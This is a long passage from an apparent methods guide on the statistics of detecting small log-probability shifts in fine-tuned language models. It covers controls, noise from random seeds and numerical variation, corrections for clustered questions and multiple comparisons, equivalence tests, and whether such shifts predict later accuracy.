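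A shuffled-text control underestimates the effect of exposure to the words, so some of that effect remains in the difference between the two models. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that randomly jumbled statements raised the probability of their words in unrelated contexts much less than readable false statements did. A counterfactual text avoids this problem by keeping the sentences readable. If one model is trained on text in which Ann was born in Paris and Bob in Rome, and the other on text with the cities swapped, both see the same names and cities equally often.

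Training on wrong labels can show how much of a gain depends on correct ones. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on correctly labelled Amazon reviews and another on reviews with deliberately wrong labels. The first scored 48.65% on film reviews and 3.34% on school mathematics, and the second scored 48.80% and 4.02%. Any effect the training had on these scores didn't depend on the labels being right.

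With two options, scoring a randomly chosen answer as correct gives an average of −log(2 cosh(*l*/2)), which is the confidence term in the earlier formula. Subtracting this average from the log-ratio score for the real answer leaves half the log-odds. Questions with no correct answer are a similar control. On the nonsense questions in *ABCD* (2026), models scored about 25% when the options marked correct were in random positions. When the researchers moved those options to match the models' preferences for certain letters and patterns in the prompt, some models consistently scored 95%.

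For Book-SORT, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of the model on four of the nine books and a second copy on four others, then test both on all nine. Each copy would be a control for the other, and the ninth book would supply placebo questions. If training raises the first copy's log-odds by $g_1$ on every question and the second copy's by $g_2$, and each copy gains a further *m* on its own books, then the first copy leads by $g_1 + m - g_2$ on its books and the second leads by $g_2 + m - g_1$ on its books. The general effects cancel when the two leads are averaged, leaving *m*. This requires the general effects to be the same for both groups of books, which is not guaranteed because Book-SORT includes a physics text and a long essay as well as novels. Repeating the experiment with the books divided differently would help.

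Even when *m* is positive, the model may have inferred which passage came first from its knowledge of the characters and plot. To test memory for order, the researcher could train one copy of the model on the book as published and another on a version with many passages swapped. Both copies would see the same sentences, but the second would see some test pairs in the opposite order. If the second copy's log-odds were lower only on those pairs, the order of the training text would be the most likely cause.

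## How large a shift arises without the cause being tested

The paired tests in the power calculations start from the hypothesis that the average change in the score is exactly zero. After fine-tuning, this is almost never true. A small change in the weights changes the log-odds *l* on a question by approximately

$$\Delta l \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial l}{\partial w_k}\,\Delta w_k$$

where the sum runs over all the model's weights $w_k$. With billions of weights, the sum is exactly zero only if the positive and negative terms happen to cancel. The average over many questions has the same form, so it also moves a little after any training. With enough questions, a test against zero will detect that movement. A more useful comparison is with the noise floor, the size of shift that arises without the cause being tested, from random seeds, unrelated training or numerical variation.

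### Detecting that a model has changed

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence of how easily log-probabilities move. It presents a method for monitoring commercial models, because customers can't normally see whether a provider has altered them. The method sends a model the one-letter prompt "x", requests a single token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most probable first tokens, which are then compared between two versions of the model.

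1. Collect ten responses from each version and average each token's log-probability within each version.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, *S*.
3. Pool the 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten, and compute *S* again. Repeat this many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of random splits in which *S* is at least as large as in the real comparison.

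The random splits show how large *S* becomes by chance, since identical requests to an unchanged model return slightly different log-probabilities.

To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 variants of each of five open-weight models. They made each variant by full fine-tuning, fine-tuning with LoRA (a common type of adapter), deleting weights, or adding random noise to the weights. The fine-tuning ran for 1 to 512 steps, each on one ordinary chat conversation. The method could detect changes as small as a single step of full fine-tuning, even though the prompt "x" was unrelated to the conversation.

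| Method | Average AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 MMLU questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Comparison of generated text | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that the test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first two intervals overlap, which leaves the overall advantage over MMLU uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. The MMLU test was also more sensitive than an ordinary comparison of accuracy because it averaged the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so gains and losses couldn't cancel.

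*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, extended the benchmark to nine models. Log-probabilities performed very well on the fine-tuned variants, while the MMLU test performed poorly.

Every method in the original study had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as far as one step of full fine-tuning did. However, the benchmark used a very low learning rate (the setting that controls step size), and practical LoRA training often uses rates 10 to 200 times higher.

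The follow-up also includes a proof that supports the argument against a null of zero. It shows that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the weights becomes undetectable from sampled tokens if one token clearly leads, but extremely easy to detect if two tokens tie for first place. The result for ties holds for almost every direction in which the weights could move, so almost any update changes the tied tokens' relative probabilities.

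Because the prompt "x" has no correct answer and *S* has no sign, a large value means that the model changed but does not show what changed or whether the model improved. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. In one of them, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

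### Numerical variation between identical requests

Log-probabilities vary between identical requests because computers round the result of each addition, which makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 gives 101.

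*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why the order of additions changes in practice. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect how the hardware groups its additions. Different chips and software versions also group them differently. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some parts of the network, and the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. Software designed to give the same result for every batch size can remove much of the variation, but only if the model, code and hardware stay fixed.

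*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities varied in four open-weight models when the same prompts were run 50 times alongside varying other requests. Most probabilities hardly moved, but for about 1% of recorded tokens, the highest and lowest values differed by around five percentage points. The variation was similar across models and chips and grew with batch size. It was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and very small near 0 and 1.

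Confident answers can still have unstable log-odds. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at every level of probability. A small change δ in the log-odds changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, so variation in the logits that barely changes a probability near 0 or 1 still appears in full in the log-odds.

This noise usually matters little in an average over many questions. At a probability of 0.5, a range of five percentage points corresponds to 0.2 nats of log-odds. If the variation is roughly normal, a range of 0.2 over 50 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.045. If every score in the earlier power calculation had this much noise, which is far more than typical, the standard deviation of the changes would rise from 0.30 to 0.31, and the *t*-test would need about 4% more questions.

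A systematic numerical difference is more serious, because adding questions doesn't average it out. It could arise from scoring the original model on one type of chip and the fine-tuned model on another. Karvonen and colleagues first measure harmless variation by running an unaltered model on every set-up they consider acceptable and pooling the results. They then look for values outside that range. For one mixture-of-experts model, pooling results from two types of chip widened the range so much that a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 became hard to detect. In a fine-tuning experiment, the simplest precaution is to score all models with the same hardware, software and batch size, and to score one of them twice.

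Rounding can also distort a small shift on individual questions. If software stores the final logits in BF16, a common 16-bit format, any logit between 16 and 32 is rounded to a multiple of 0.125, so the log-odds between two such answers change in steps of 0.125 nats. A shift of 0.05 nats then leaves most questions unchanged and moves the others by a full step. The average shift may still be about right, but computing the final logits in a 32-bit format avoids the problem.

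Rounding helps explain why exact ties occur. The follow-up to Log Probability Tracking ran 20,000 very short prompts three times each on nine models at temperature zero. Depending on the model, the first token differed between runs for 105 to 1,182 of the prompts.

### Which services return log-probabilities

Only some commercial model endpoints return log-probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request. These included endpoints for all the available xAI models, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models. Fireworks AI and Azure returned the 5 most probable tokens at each position, xAI returned 8, and the others returned 20.

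These terms can change without notice. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface. Some commercial access has continued. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) graded replies with the first-token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Some services also hide the reasoning of reasoning models, so a customer can't see the first token the model produced.

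A list of the 20 most probable tokens is usually enough to score the letters A and B. It would not be enough for the Reversal Curse test, where the correct name was too improbable to appear. If the correct answer is missing, the researcher knows only that its log-probability is no higher than the lowest one returned.

### Training runs as the unit of replication

Testing one fine-tuned model on thousands of questions can measure that model very precisely. But a claim about the training data also covers what would happen if someone trained on the same data again, so the relevant sample size is the number of training runs. Runs differ even with identical data because a number called the training seed determines random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA weights.

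For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks comparing ways to train a model to reason in Greek. They then repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

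They estimated a standard deviation between runs of 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7. The earlier formula for the number of questions also gives the number of seeds needed for each training method if the variance of the differences is replaced with twice the variance between runs. For 90% power at the 5% level, detecting their largest single-run effect of 6.3 points would have required about 11 seeds per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40. One comparison, a difference of 6.9 points between training recipes, was statistically significant (p = 0.0008) because it used 15 independently trained models.

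Results also varied between training runs in other experiments. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training seeds of the same method scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a mathematics test, while drawing new answers from a single trained model typically changed its score by only 0.006. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), more training data appeared to cut the error rate from 4.9% to 3.5% in one series of runs, but the average over three new seeds stayed at about 4% whatever the amount of data. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a model was trained on its own majority answers and tested on the same 175 problems in each run. One run learned 20 problems and lost 11, a net gain of 9, while a second learned 19 and lost 29, a net loss of 10.

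The spread is sometimes small. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 18 percentage points on one small reasoning task but only 0.24 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Even on BoolQ, two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained five models on different random samples from one pool of documents and found very little variation in their behaviour.

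Most of these results concern accuracy or generated text, so they don't establish how much log-odds vary between seeds. Part of the variation in the Greek experiment came from the answer format, since the worst run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Comparing the log-probabilities of only the allowed answers would avoid some of that noise. The Greek models' reasoning stayed in Greek with every seed, so two measures on the same runs can have very different amounts of noise.

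Repeating the training matters less when an effect is very large. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained each of its tutoring models only once, but the same failure appeared in 100% of cases at every LoRA size tested, and again on 200 new cases. The random seed is an unlikely explanation for such a consistent result, but it is one of the first explanations to check for a shift of a few hundredths of a nat.

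Rerunning with the same seed measures numerical variation and other differences in execution, but not the variation between seeds. *LODESTAR* (2026), a system for choosing between candidate answers, scored within 0.0010 of its original result when rerun with the same seed, while the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.0054. Using the same-seed difference as the noise floor would have understated the variation between seeds about fivefold.

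### An effect that is significant across questions but not across runs

Suppose a researcher tests a book-trained model and its matched control on 5,000 questions. The book-trained model's log-odds are 0.020 higher on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. The standard error is $0.3/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.0042, so *t* is 4.7 and p is far below 0.001. The researcher then trains four more pairs of models with new seeds.

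| Pair of runs | Average difference in log-odds | *t* across questions | p across questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.020 | 4.7 | < 0.001 |
| 2 | −0.012 | −2.8 | 0.005 |
| 3 | +0.009 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| 4 | +0.024 | 5.7 | < 0.001 |
| 5 | −0.016 | −3.8 | < 0.001 |

Every pair shows a significant difference, but two of the five differences point the wrong way. The p-values are correct for the individual pairs of models, which really do differ. To learn about the books, the researcher should treat the five averages as the data. Their mean is 0.005 and their standard deviation is 0.018, which gives a standard error of $0.018/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.008. With four degrees of freedom, *t* is 0.6 and p is 0.57.

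More questions would hardly help. If τ is the standard deviation between pairs of runs, σ the standard deviation between questions, *m* the number of pairs and *n* the number of questions, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mn}}$$

provided the question-level differences are independent from run to run. Ten times as many questions would reduce the standard error only from 0.0082 to 0.0080, while ten pairs of runs instead of five would reduce it to 0.0058. If the true effect is 0.005, detecting it with 80% power would take about 105 pairs.

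With very few runs, a permutation test also cannot produce a small p-value. Three book-trained models and three controls can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With four models in each group it is 0.03, and with five it is 0.008.

Domingues and colleagues gave each model and its control the same seed, which removes differences in the starting weights. Randomness can still affect the two runs differently because they train on different text. The researchers fine-tuned 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, and they warn that their confidence intervals omit the variation between seeds. The paired *t*-test in Book-SORT also treated questions rather than training runs as its samples, so its p-value doesn't show whether a second pair of models would have shown the same advantage.

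### Questions that share a passage

Clustered standard errors allow for the overlap in information between questions about the same passage. In Miller's paired version, with $d_i$ the difference on question *i* and *c* a group of related questions, the formula is equivalent to

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The calculation adds the deviations within each group before squaring, so the standard error grows when they have the same sign. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error of Anthropic models' scores from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of about three. The factor was 1.9 on a test with each question translated into several languages, but only 1.1 on another reading test.

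When groups are large, even a very small correlation within them can greatly increase the variance. If every group has *k* questions and the correlation between two differences in the same group is ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. Book-SORT's 36,000 pairs come from nine books, about 4,000 per book. A correlation of just 0.001 would multiply the variance by five and the standard error by 2.2. A result with p = 0.01 when the pairs are treated as independent would then have p = 0.25. Clustered formulas are unreliable with only nine groups, but a researcher can average the difference within each book and run a *t*-test on the nine averages.

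### Many checkpoints and comparisons

When an experiment tests several models and checkpoints, as Book-SORT did, the threshold for significance should be stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Book-SORT made ten comparisons between a book-trained model and its control, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.005, and a result reported as p < 0.01 might not meet it.

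Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction, with more power. It compares the smallest of *k* p-values with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods are conservative for successive checkpoints, which share most of their training and so tend to give similar results. For the same reason, five checkpoints from one run don't count as five replications.

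Reporting only the best checkpoint also exaggerates the effect. If there were no real effect and five checkpoints gave independent results, the highest would on average be 1.16 standard errors above zero. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint in advance, or by selecting it on one set of questions and testing it on another.

### Intervals and the smallest effect of interest

Some shift is almost certain, so its size is more informative than whether it differs from zero. A researcher can choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then report a confidence interval for the shift and compare it with that threshold. The threshold depends on the purpose of the experiment, but it rarely makes sense to set it below the usual spread between seeds. The table uses a threshold of 0.05 nats.

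| Average shift and 95% interval | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.004 (0.001 to 0.007) | Different from zero, but too small to matter |
| 0.080 (0.060 to 0.100) | Large enough to matter |
| 0.020 (−0.040 to 0.080) | Inconclusive |
| 0.000 (−0.020 to 0.020) | No effect large enough to matter |

The p-value against zero is below 0.05 in the first two rows and above it in the last two, so a 0.05 threshold groups together results with very different meanings. The interval must account for the variation that matters for the claim. If it accounts only for variation across questions, the first row describes only one pair of models, and the books might still have no effect on average.

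An equivalence test makes the judgement in the last row formal by testing whether the data rule out effects of 0.05 nats or more in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05. In the example with five pairs of runs, this interval is −0.012 to 0.022, so the experiment rules out an average effect of 0.05 nats, even though it can't distinguish the observed 0.005 from zero. If the smallest effect of interest were 0.02, the same data would be inconclusive, and the researcher would need more training runs.

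## Whether a small shift predicts a later change in accuracy

A small rise in the log-probability of correct answers could be the start of a larger one that, with more training, makes those answers rank first. Whether this happens depends on how far each correct answer is from ranking first and whether the shift keeps growing. In the earlier power calculation, the log-odds had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A uniform rise of 0.05 lifts accuracy from 50% to 52%, and a rise of 0.5 lifts it to 69%. On a harder test with a mean of −3 and the same standard deviation, a rise of 0.5 lifts accuracy from 0.1% to 0.6%.

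Most of the evidence on how such shifts develop comes from pretraining, where compute varies by factors of thousands. Fine-tuning is usually much shorter and starts from a model that already has preferences among the answers, so the findings apply to it only partly.

### Probability on the wrong answers

Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier results for ARC Challenge show why log-probabilities look promising as forecasts and why they can fail. The raw log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute on most questions, but the correlation was much weaker after renormalising over the options, because the probabilities of the wrong answers change too. Suppose the correct answer's log-probability rises from −3.0 to −2.0 while that of the most likely wrong answer rises from −2.5 to −1.2. The raw score has improved by 1 nat, but the correct answer now trails by 0.8 nats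 instead of 0.5.

Wrong answers usually became more probable with more compute, but not at a predictable rate. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two questions had the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong answers could differ by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem, because accuracy depends on whether any wrong answer is more probable than the correct one on each question. A continuous score isn't enough to solve it either, since the Brier score was no better correlated with compute than the renormalised probability was.

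These correlations compare models of very different sizes and stages of pretraining, so they don't show that a shift of a few hundredths of a nat from fine-tuning will continue. The problem with wrong answers also applies to fine-tuning, because training on a topic can make all the plausible answers more probable. The log-odds of the correct answer against the most probable wrong answer are therefore more relevant to forecasting accuracy than the log-probability of the correct answer alone.

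### Small models as a guide to larger ones

DataDecide directly tested whether results from small models predict which of two collections of pretraining text will give higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues pretrained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better collection in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs.

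In small models, the probability of the correct answer predicted the winner at least as well as accuracy did. Using probability scores, Magnusson and colleagues correctly predicted more than 80% of the comparisons on benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag with 0.01% of the compute needed for the largest models. Once models used more than a tenth of the target compute, however, accuracy tended to become the better predictor, and the raw probability sometimes predicted less well as the models grew.

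In DataDecide, raw probabilities predicted better than accuracy at small scale. The renormalised probability and the margin, which compare the correct answer with the wrong ones, behaved much like accuracy and, like it, predicted better than raw probabilities near the target scale. The log-ratio score is the logarithm of the renormalised probability, so DataDecide gives little reason to expect it to forecast better than accuracy at small scale. The total probability on all the options, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the correct answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may indicate exposure to the subject of the test. An early rise in the raw score may therefore reflect familiarity with a topic before the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

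The results also differed between subjects. On two programming benchmarks, the small models correctly predicted about 80% of comparisons between large models when ranked by the probability of the correct answer, up from near chance when ranked by accuracy. On two mathematics benchmarks, switching to probability brought no such improvement unless the researchers also ranked the large models by probability, in which case the small models predicted more than 80% of the comparisons. In mathematics, a higher probability at small scale therefore predicted a higher probability at large scale, but not more correct answers.

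In *Signal and Noise*, using bits per byte improved both the signal-to-noise ratio and forecasts. Decisions between text collections based on small models improved on 90% of benchmarks, and the error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's score fell on 73.3%. On GSM8K, the share of correct decisions rose from 46.0% to 76.7%. But *Signal and Noise* judges whether a decision is correct by using the same score for the small and large models. The improvement therefore seems to mean that bits per byte predicts later bits per byte, not necessarily later accuracy. That would also explain why GSM8K became predictable in *Signal and Noise* when DataDecide could barely predict accuracy on it.

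For fine-tuning, the closest equivalent would be to compare several training sets with short runs, then check which give the highest accuracy after long runs. DataDecide suggests this could work when the training sets differ a lot. It provides less evidence about a single text whose effect is barely larger than the variation between seeds.

### Forecasts from worked solutions

More recent work uses probabilities over a whole solution instead of a final answer. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions written by stronger models and recorded how the models being tested predicted each token. The ten measures included the rank of the solution's next token in the model's predictions and whether it was among the five most probable. Each measure was averaged over the tokens with eight different weightings,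 which gave 80 scores.

The researchers trained a ranking method on some benchmarks and tested it on others, using 18 reasoning models. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' accuracy, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. Single scores reached 0.54. A log-probability of the solution, weighted by the probability the stronger model assigned to each token, reached only 0.33. So the models' predictions contained information about their accuracy, but the average log-probability captured little of it.

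On the DataDecide collections, one of the 80 scores correctly predicted more than 85% of comparisons of the large models' accuracy, using about 1/100,000 of the large models' compute. Predicting equally well from the small models' own accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute. Because the score predicted accuracy, this result is better evidence for an early signal than a forecast of later probabilities would be.

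Patel and colleagues also used the first 80,000 steps of one pretraining run to forecast accuracy at step 1.4 million. The proxy's forecasts had a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But the proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, so its advantage came partly from avoiding very large errors.

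One experiment came closer to fine-tuning by following a 7-billion-parameter model through post-training. The scores followed smooth curves that Patel and colleagues could extend to nearly twice the compute, and the scores' average rank correlation with accuracy across the checkpoints was 0.84. However, any score that rises steadily during training will correlate with accuracy if accuracy does too. The experiment had no matched control, and no single score was best in every setting. A researcher who chose among 80 scores after seeing the results could easily find one that appeared to predict them.

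### How gains from a new fact accumulate and fade

A shift is more likely to grow if each exposure to a fact adds to the effect of the last. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The models saw 40 passages ten times word for word, another 40 ten times in different wordings, and another 40 only once. Repetitions were 100 steps apart.

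The researchers then measured the log-probability of the phrase that completed each test sentence. Some sentences were copied from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several facts. The log-probability rose soon after each exposure to the passage, then declined until the next one. The rise was largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that required combining facts. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains than varied wording, but its gains faded faster, so both methods ended at a similar level.

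Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed down. In a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 500 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the peak removed roughly 15% to 25% of the gain. Chang and colleagues infer that gains on a fact can't accumulate if each one disappears before the next exposure.

A simplified calculation shows how much the gap matters. Suppose each exposure adds 0.1 nats to the log-odds of the correct answer, and that the gains add up but fade separately. If each loses 20% of its original size with every tenfold increase in steps, the amount left after *t* steps is

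$$0.1\,(1 - 0.2\log_{10} t)$$

and nothing remains after 100,000 steps. The table gives the total just before the next exposure. Its last column applies to a question where the wrong answer starts 0.40 nats ahead, as in the first example with A and B.

| Steps between exposures | Total gain in the long run (nats) | Exposures needed to change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 18 |
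| 10,000 | 0.07 | Never changes |
| 100,000 | 0 | Never changes |

The first exposure has the same immediate effect in every row, so a measurement taken right after it can't show whether the answer will eventually change.

Other pretraining results fit this account. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the probability that the model recalled it correctly. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models both learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining.

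Chang and colleagues did not test what the models would write, so their claim that accumulated probability leads to correct answers is a hypothesis. They also measured the raw log-probability of one phrase without comparing it to wrong alternatives, so some of the rise may reflect familiarity with the phrase.

In fine-tuning, a model usually sees each text once per epoch, so the gaps between exposures can be very short. Book-SORT's models saw the same passage about every 19 steps, which should have allowed gains to accumulate. But in five epochs they saw it only five times. If each exposure had added 0.004 nats to the log-odds, the total would have been at most 0.02, and accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point. So the lack of a visible effect after five epochs doesn't show that the shift would never have grown.

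Gains from fine-tuning may also fade quickly if the model is later trained on something else, because fine-tuning generally uses small batches. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 128 sequences, each exposure raised the log-probability more, but the estimated amount of text needed to erase the gain fell from about 100 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Both estimates are rough because they extend well beyond the period the researchers measured.

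### Evidence from fine-tuning

The most direct evidence from fine-tuning gives reason not to treat log-probability as an early indicator of accuracy. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics, in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In each run, they selected the checkpoint with the highest average log-probability per token on held-out reference answers. These checkpoints were on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the final ones (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32).

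Sampling error in the log-probabilities doesn't seem to explain the result. In 60 of the mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 310 improved the accuracy of the checkpoints chosen by log-probability by only 0.05 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. With the same extra data, checkpoints chosen by the accuracy of their generated answers improved by 0.32 points. The result was similar in twelve new runs on common-sense questions, where the checkpoints chosen by log-probability scored 0.96 points below the final ones.

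Growing overconfidence could produce this pattern. As training continues, a model may solve more problems while assigning very low probabilities to some tokens in the reference answers, and a logarithmic score penalises those tokens heavily. Chang, Zhang and Wu's result shows that likelihood and accuracy can move in opposite directions within one fine-tuning run, but it doesn't directly apply to the log-odds of A and B because they scored whole written answers.

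*Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compared training objectives and found closer agreement. Objectives that gave a higher average probability on the training text also tended to give higher accuracy on the tests. The study averaged probabilities, not their logarithms, so a few very improbable tokens had little influence. It also measured these probabilities on the training text, where a higher value may partly reflect memorisation.

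Lower confidence can also raise the log-ratio score without improving accuracy. In the Arabic experiment, Haj Ahmed and colleagues found accuracy gains close to zero in several models that had become less certain.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) provides stronger support for a hidden early stage. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match 800 medical terms with their codes in a standard catalogue. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term to find codes that the model sometimes produced even though greedy decoding might miss them. The model learned these codes after an average of 2.9 epochs, compared with 11.4 for the others. Codes that appeared in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 epoch, while those that appeared less often took 3.4.

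A higher starting probability went with faster learning, which is a dose-response relationship. It remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the terms and codes appeared in the medical literature. Fifty samples give a crude measure of probability, because a code with a probability of 1% would be missing from all fifty about 60% of the time. Log-probabilities could have distinguished among the codes that never appeared.

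However, this experiment used the probability before training as the predictor, not a shift caused by training. The model then trained directly on the codes in question. When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained it on one set of gene-related terms and tested it on another, only 22 of 379 initially wrong answers (5.8%) became correct at any point in 20 epochs. Half of those changes came by the third epoch, so they don't look like the result of small gains slowly accumulating. The model also got 24 of the 43 codes it knew at the start wrong at least once during training.

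### Testing the prediction

To test whether a small shift is the start of a larger one, a researcher can predict the effect of more training and then run it. The prediction should specify the score, the questions, the amounts of training and the expected accuracy at each amount. The table shows three possible predictions for the earlier example, in which accuracy starts at 50% and one epoch raises the log-odds by an average of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

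| Epochs | Shift proportional to epochs | Shift grows by 0.05 per doubling | Shift stops growing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.9% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 53.8% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 57.6% | 51.9% |

The first two predictions agree up to two epochs, so the test needs a wide range of doses. If the log-odds rise as predicted but accuracy doesn't, the gains are probably on questions the model already answered correctly or was still too far from answering correctly. If both stop rising, the small shift was real but didn't lead to a larger one.

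The simplest way to try to enlarge the effect is to train for more epochs, but this mainly repeats the same sentences. Adding paraphrases tests whether the effect depends on exact wording. Using a larger model may also help, since Chang and colleagues found bigger gains per exposure at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Larger models also start with different abilities, so the prediction should be about the gap between the trained model and its control at each size.

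Each dose of training needs its own matched control and several seeds. More training can lower the model's confidence and improve its command of the format, so a rising curve alone doesn't identify the cause. Separate runs for each dose are safer than checkpoints from one long run, because many schedules reduce the learning rate over the planned length of the run. The first epoch of an eight-epoch run may therefore differ from a complete one-epoch run.

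A stricter test is to predict which answers will change. The researcher averages the shift on each question over several short runs, then uses these averages to predict the answers in longer runs with new seeds. The predictions have to be more accurate than predictions based only on the log-odds before fine-tuning, because answers to questions with log-odds close to zero are the most likely to change anyway.

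It seems possible to forecast the results of fine-tuning in general. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted the final performance of fine-tuning runs from properties of the dataset and a short trial run, and did better than extrapolating from the early results. The method drew on more than 1,300 runs of one model and combined many measurements, so the result doesn't show that a small rise in the correct answer's log-probability would be enough to predict a later change in accuracy.

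## Whether the scored probability matches what the model writes

A shift in log-probability can be real, and can come from the training text, without changing what the model writes for its users. A likelihood score gives the probability of an answer at one position in one prompt, often after the researcher has written the start of the reply. It is easy to confuse three quantities:

- The supplied-start probability is the probability of an answer after an opening that the researcher wrote, such as "Answer: Segment" in Book-SORT.
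- The free-writing rate is the share of replies that give the answer when the model writes the whole reply itself, without reasoning first.
- The rate after reasoning is the share of replies that end with the answer when the model writes out its reasoning first.

Under plain sampling, the supplied-start probability equals the free-writing rate if the model always opens its reply with the supplied words. Suppose instead that it opens only 5% of its replies that way and then chooses A with probability 0.60. The other 95% are full sentences, which name A 40% of the time. The free-writing rate is then 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.41. If fine-tuning raises the 0.60 to 0.65 and changes nothing else, the log-odds after the supplied opening rise by 0.21, but the free-writing rate rises only to 0.4125. Fine-tuning would probably affect both kinds of reply, but the score can't show whether it did.

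### First-token probabilities and written answers

Many benchmarks compare the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply, without supplying an opening. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked how often the most probable letter differed from the choice in the written answer. They gave six chat models 414 survey questions on public issues, each with the options in ten orders, and trained a classifier to read the choice from the text. Among the Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. On MMLU, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2.

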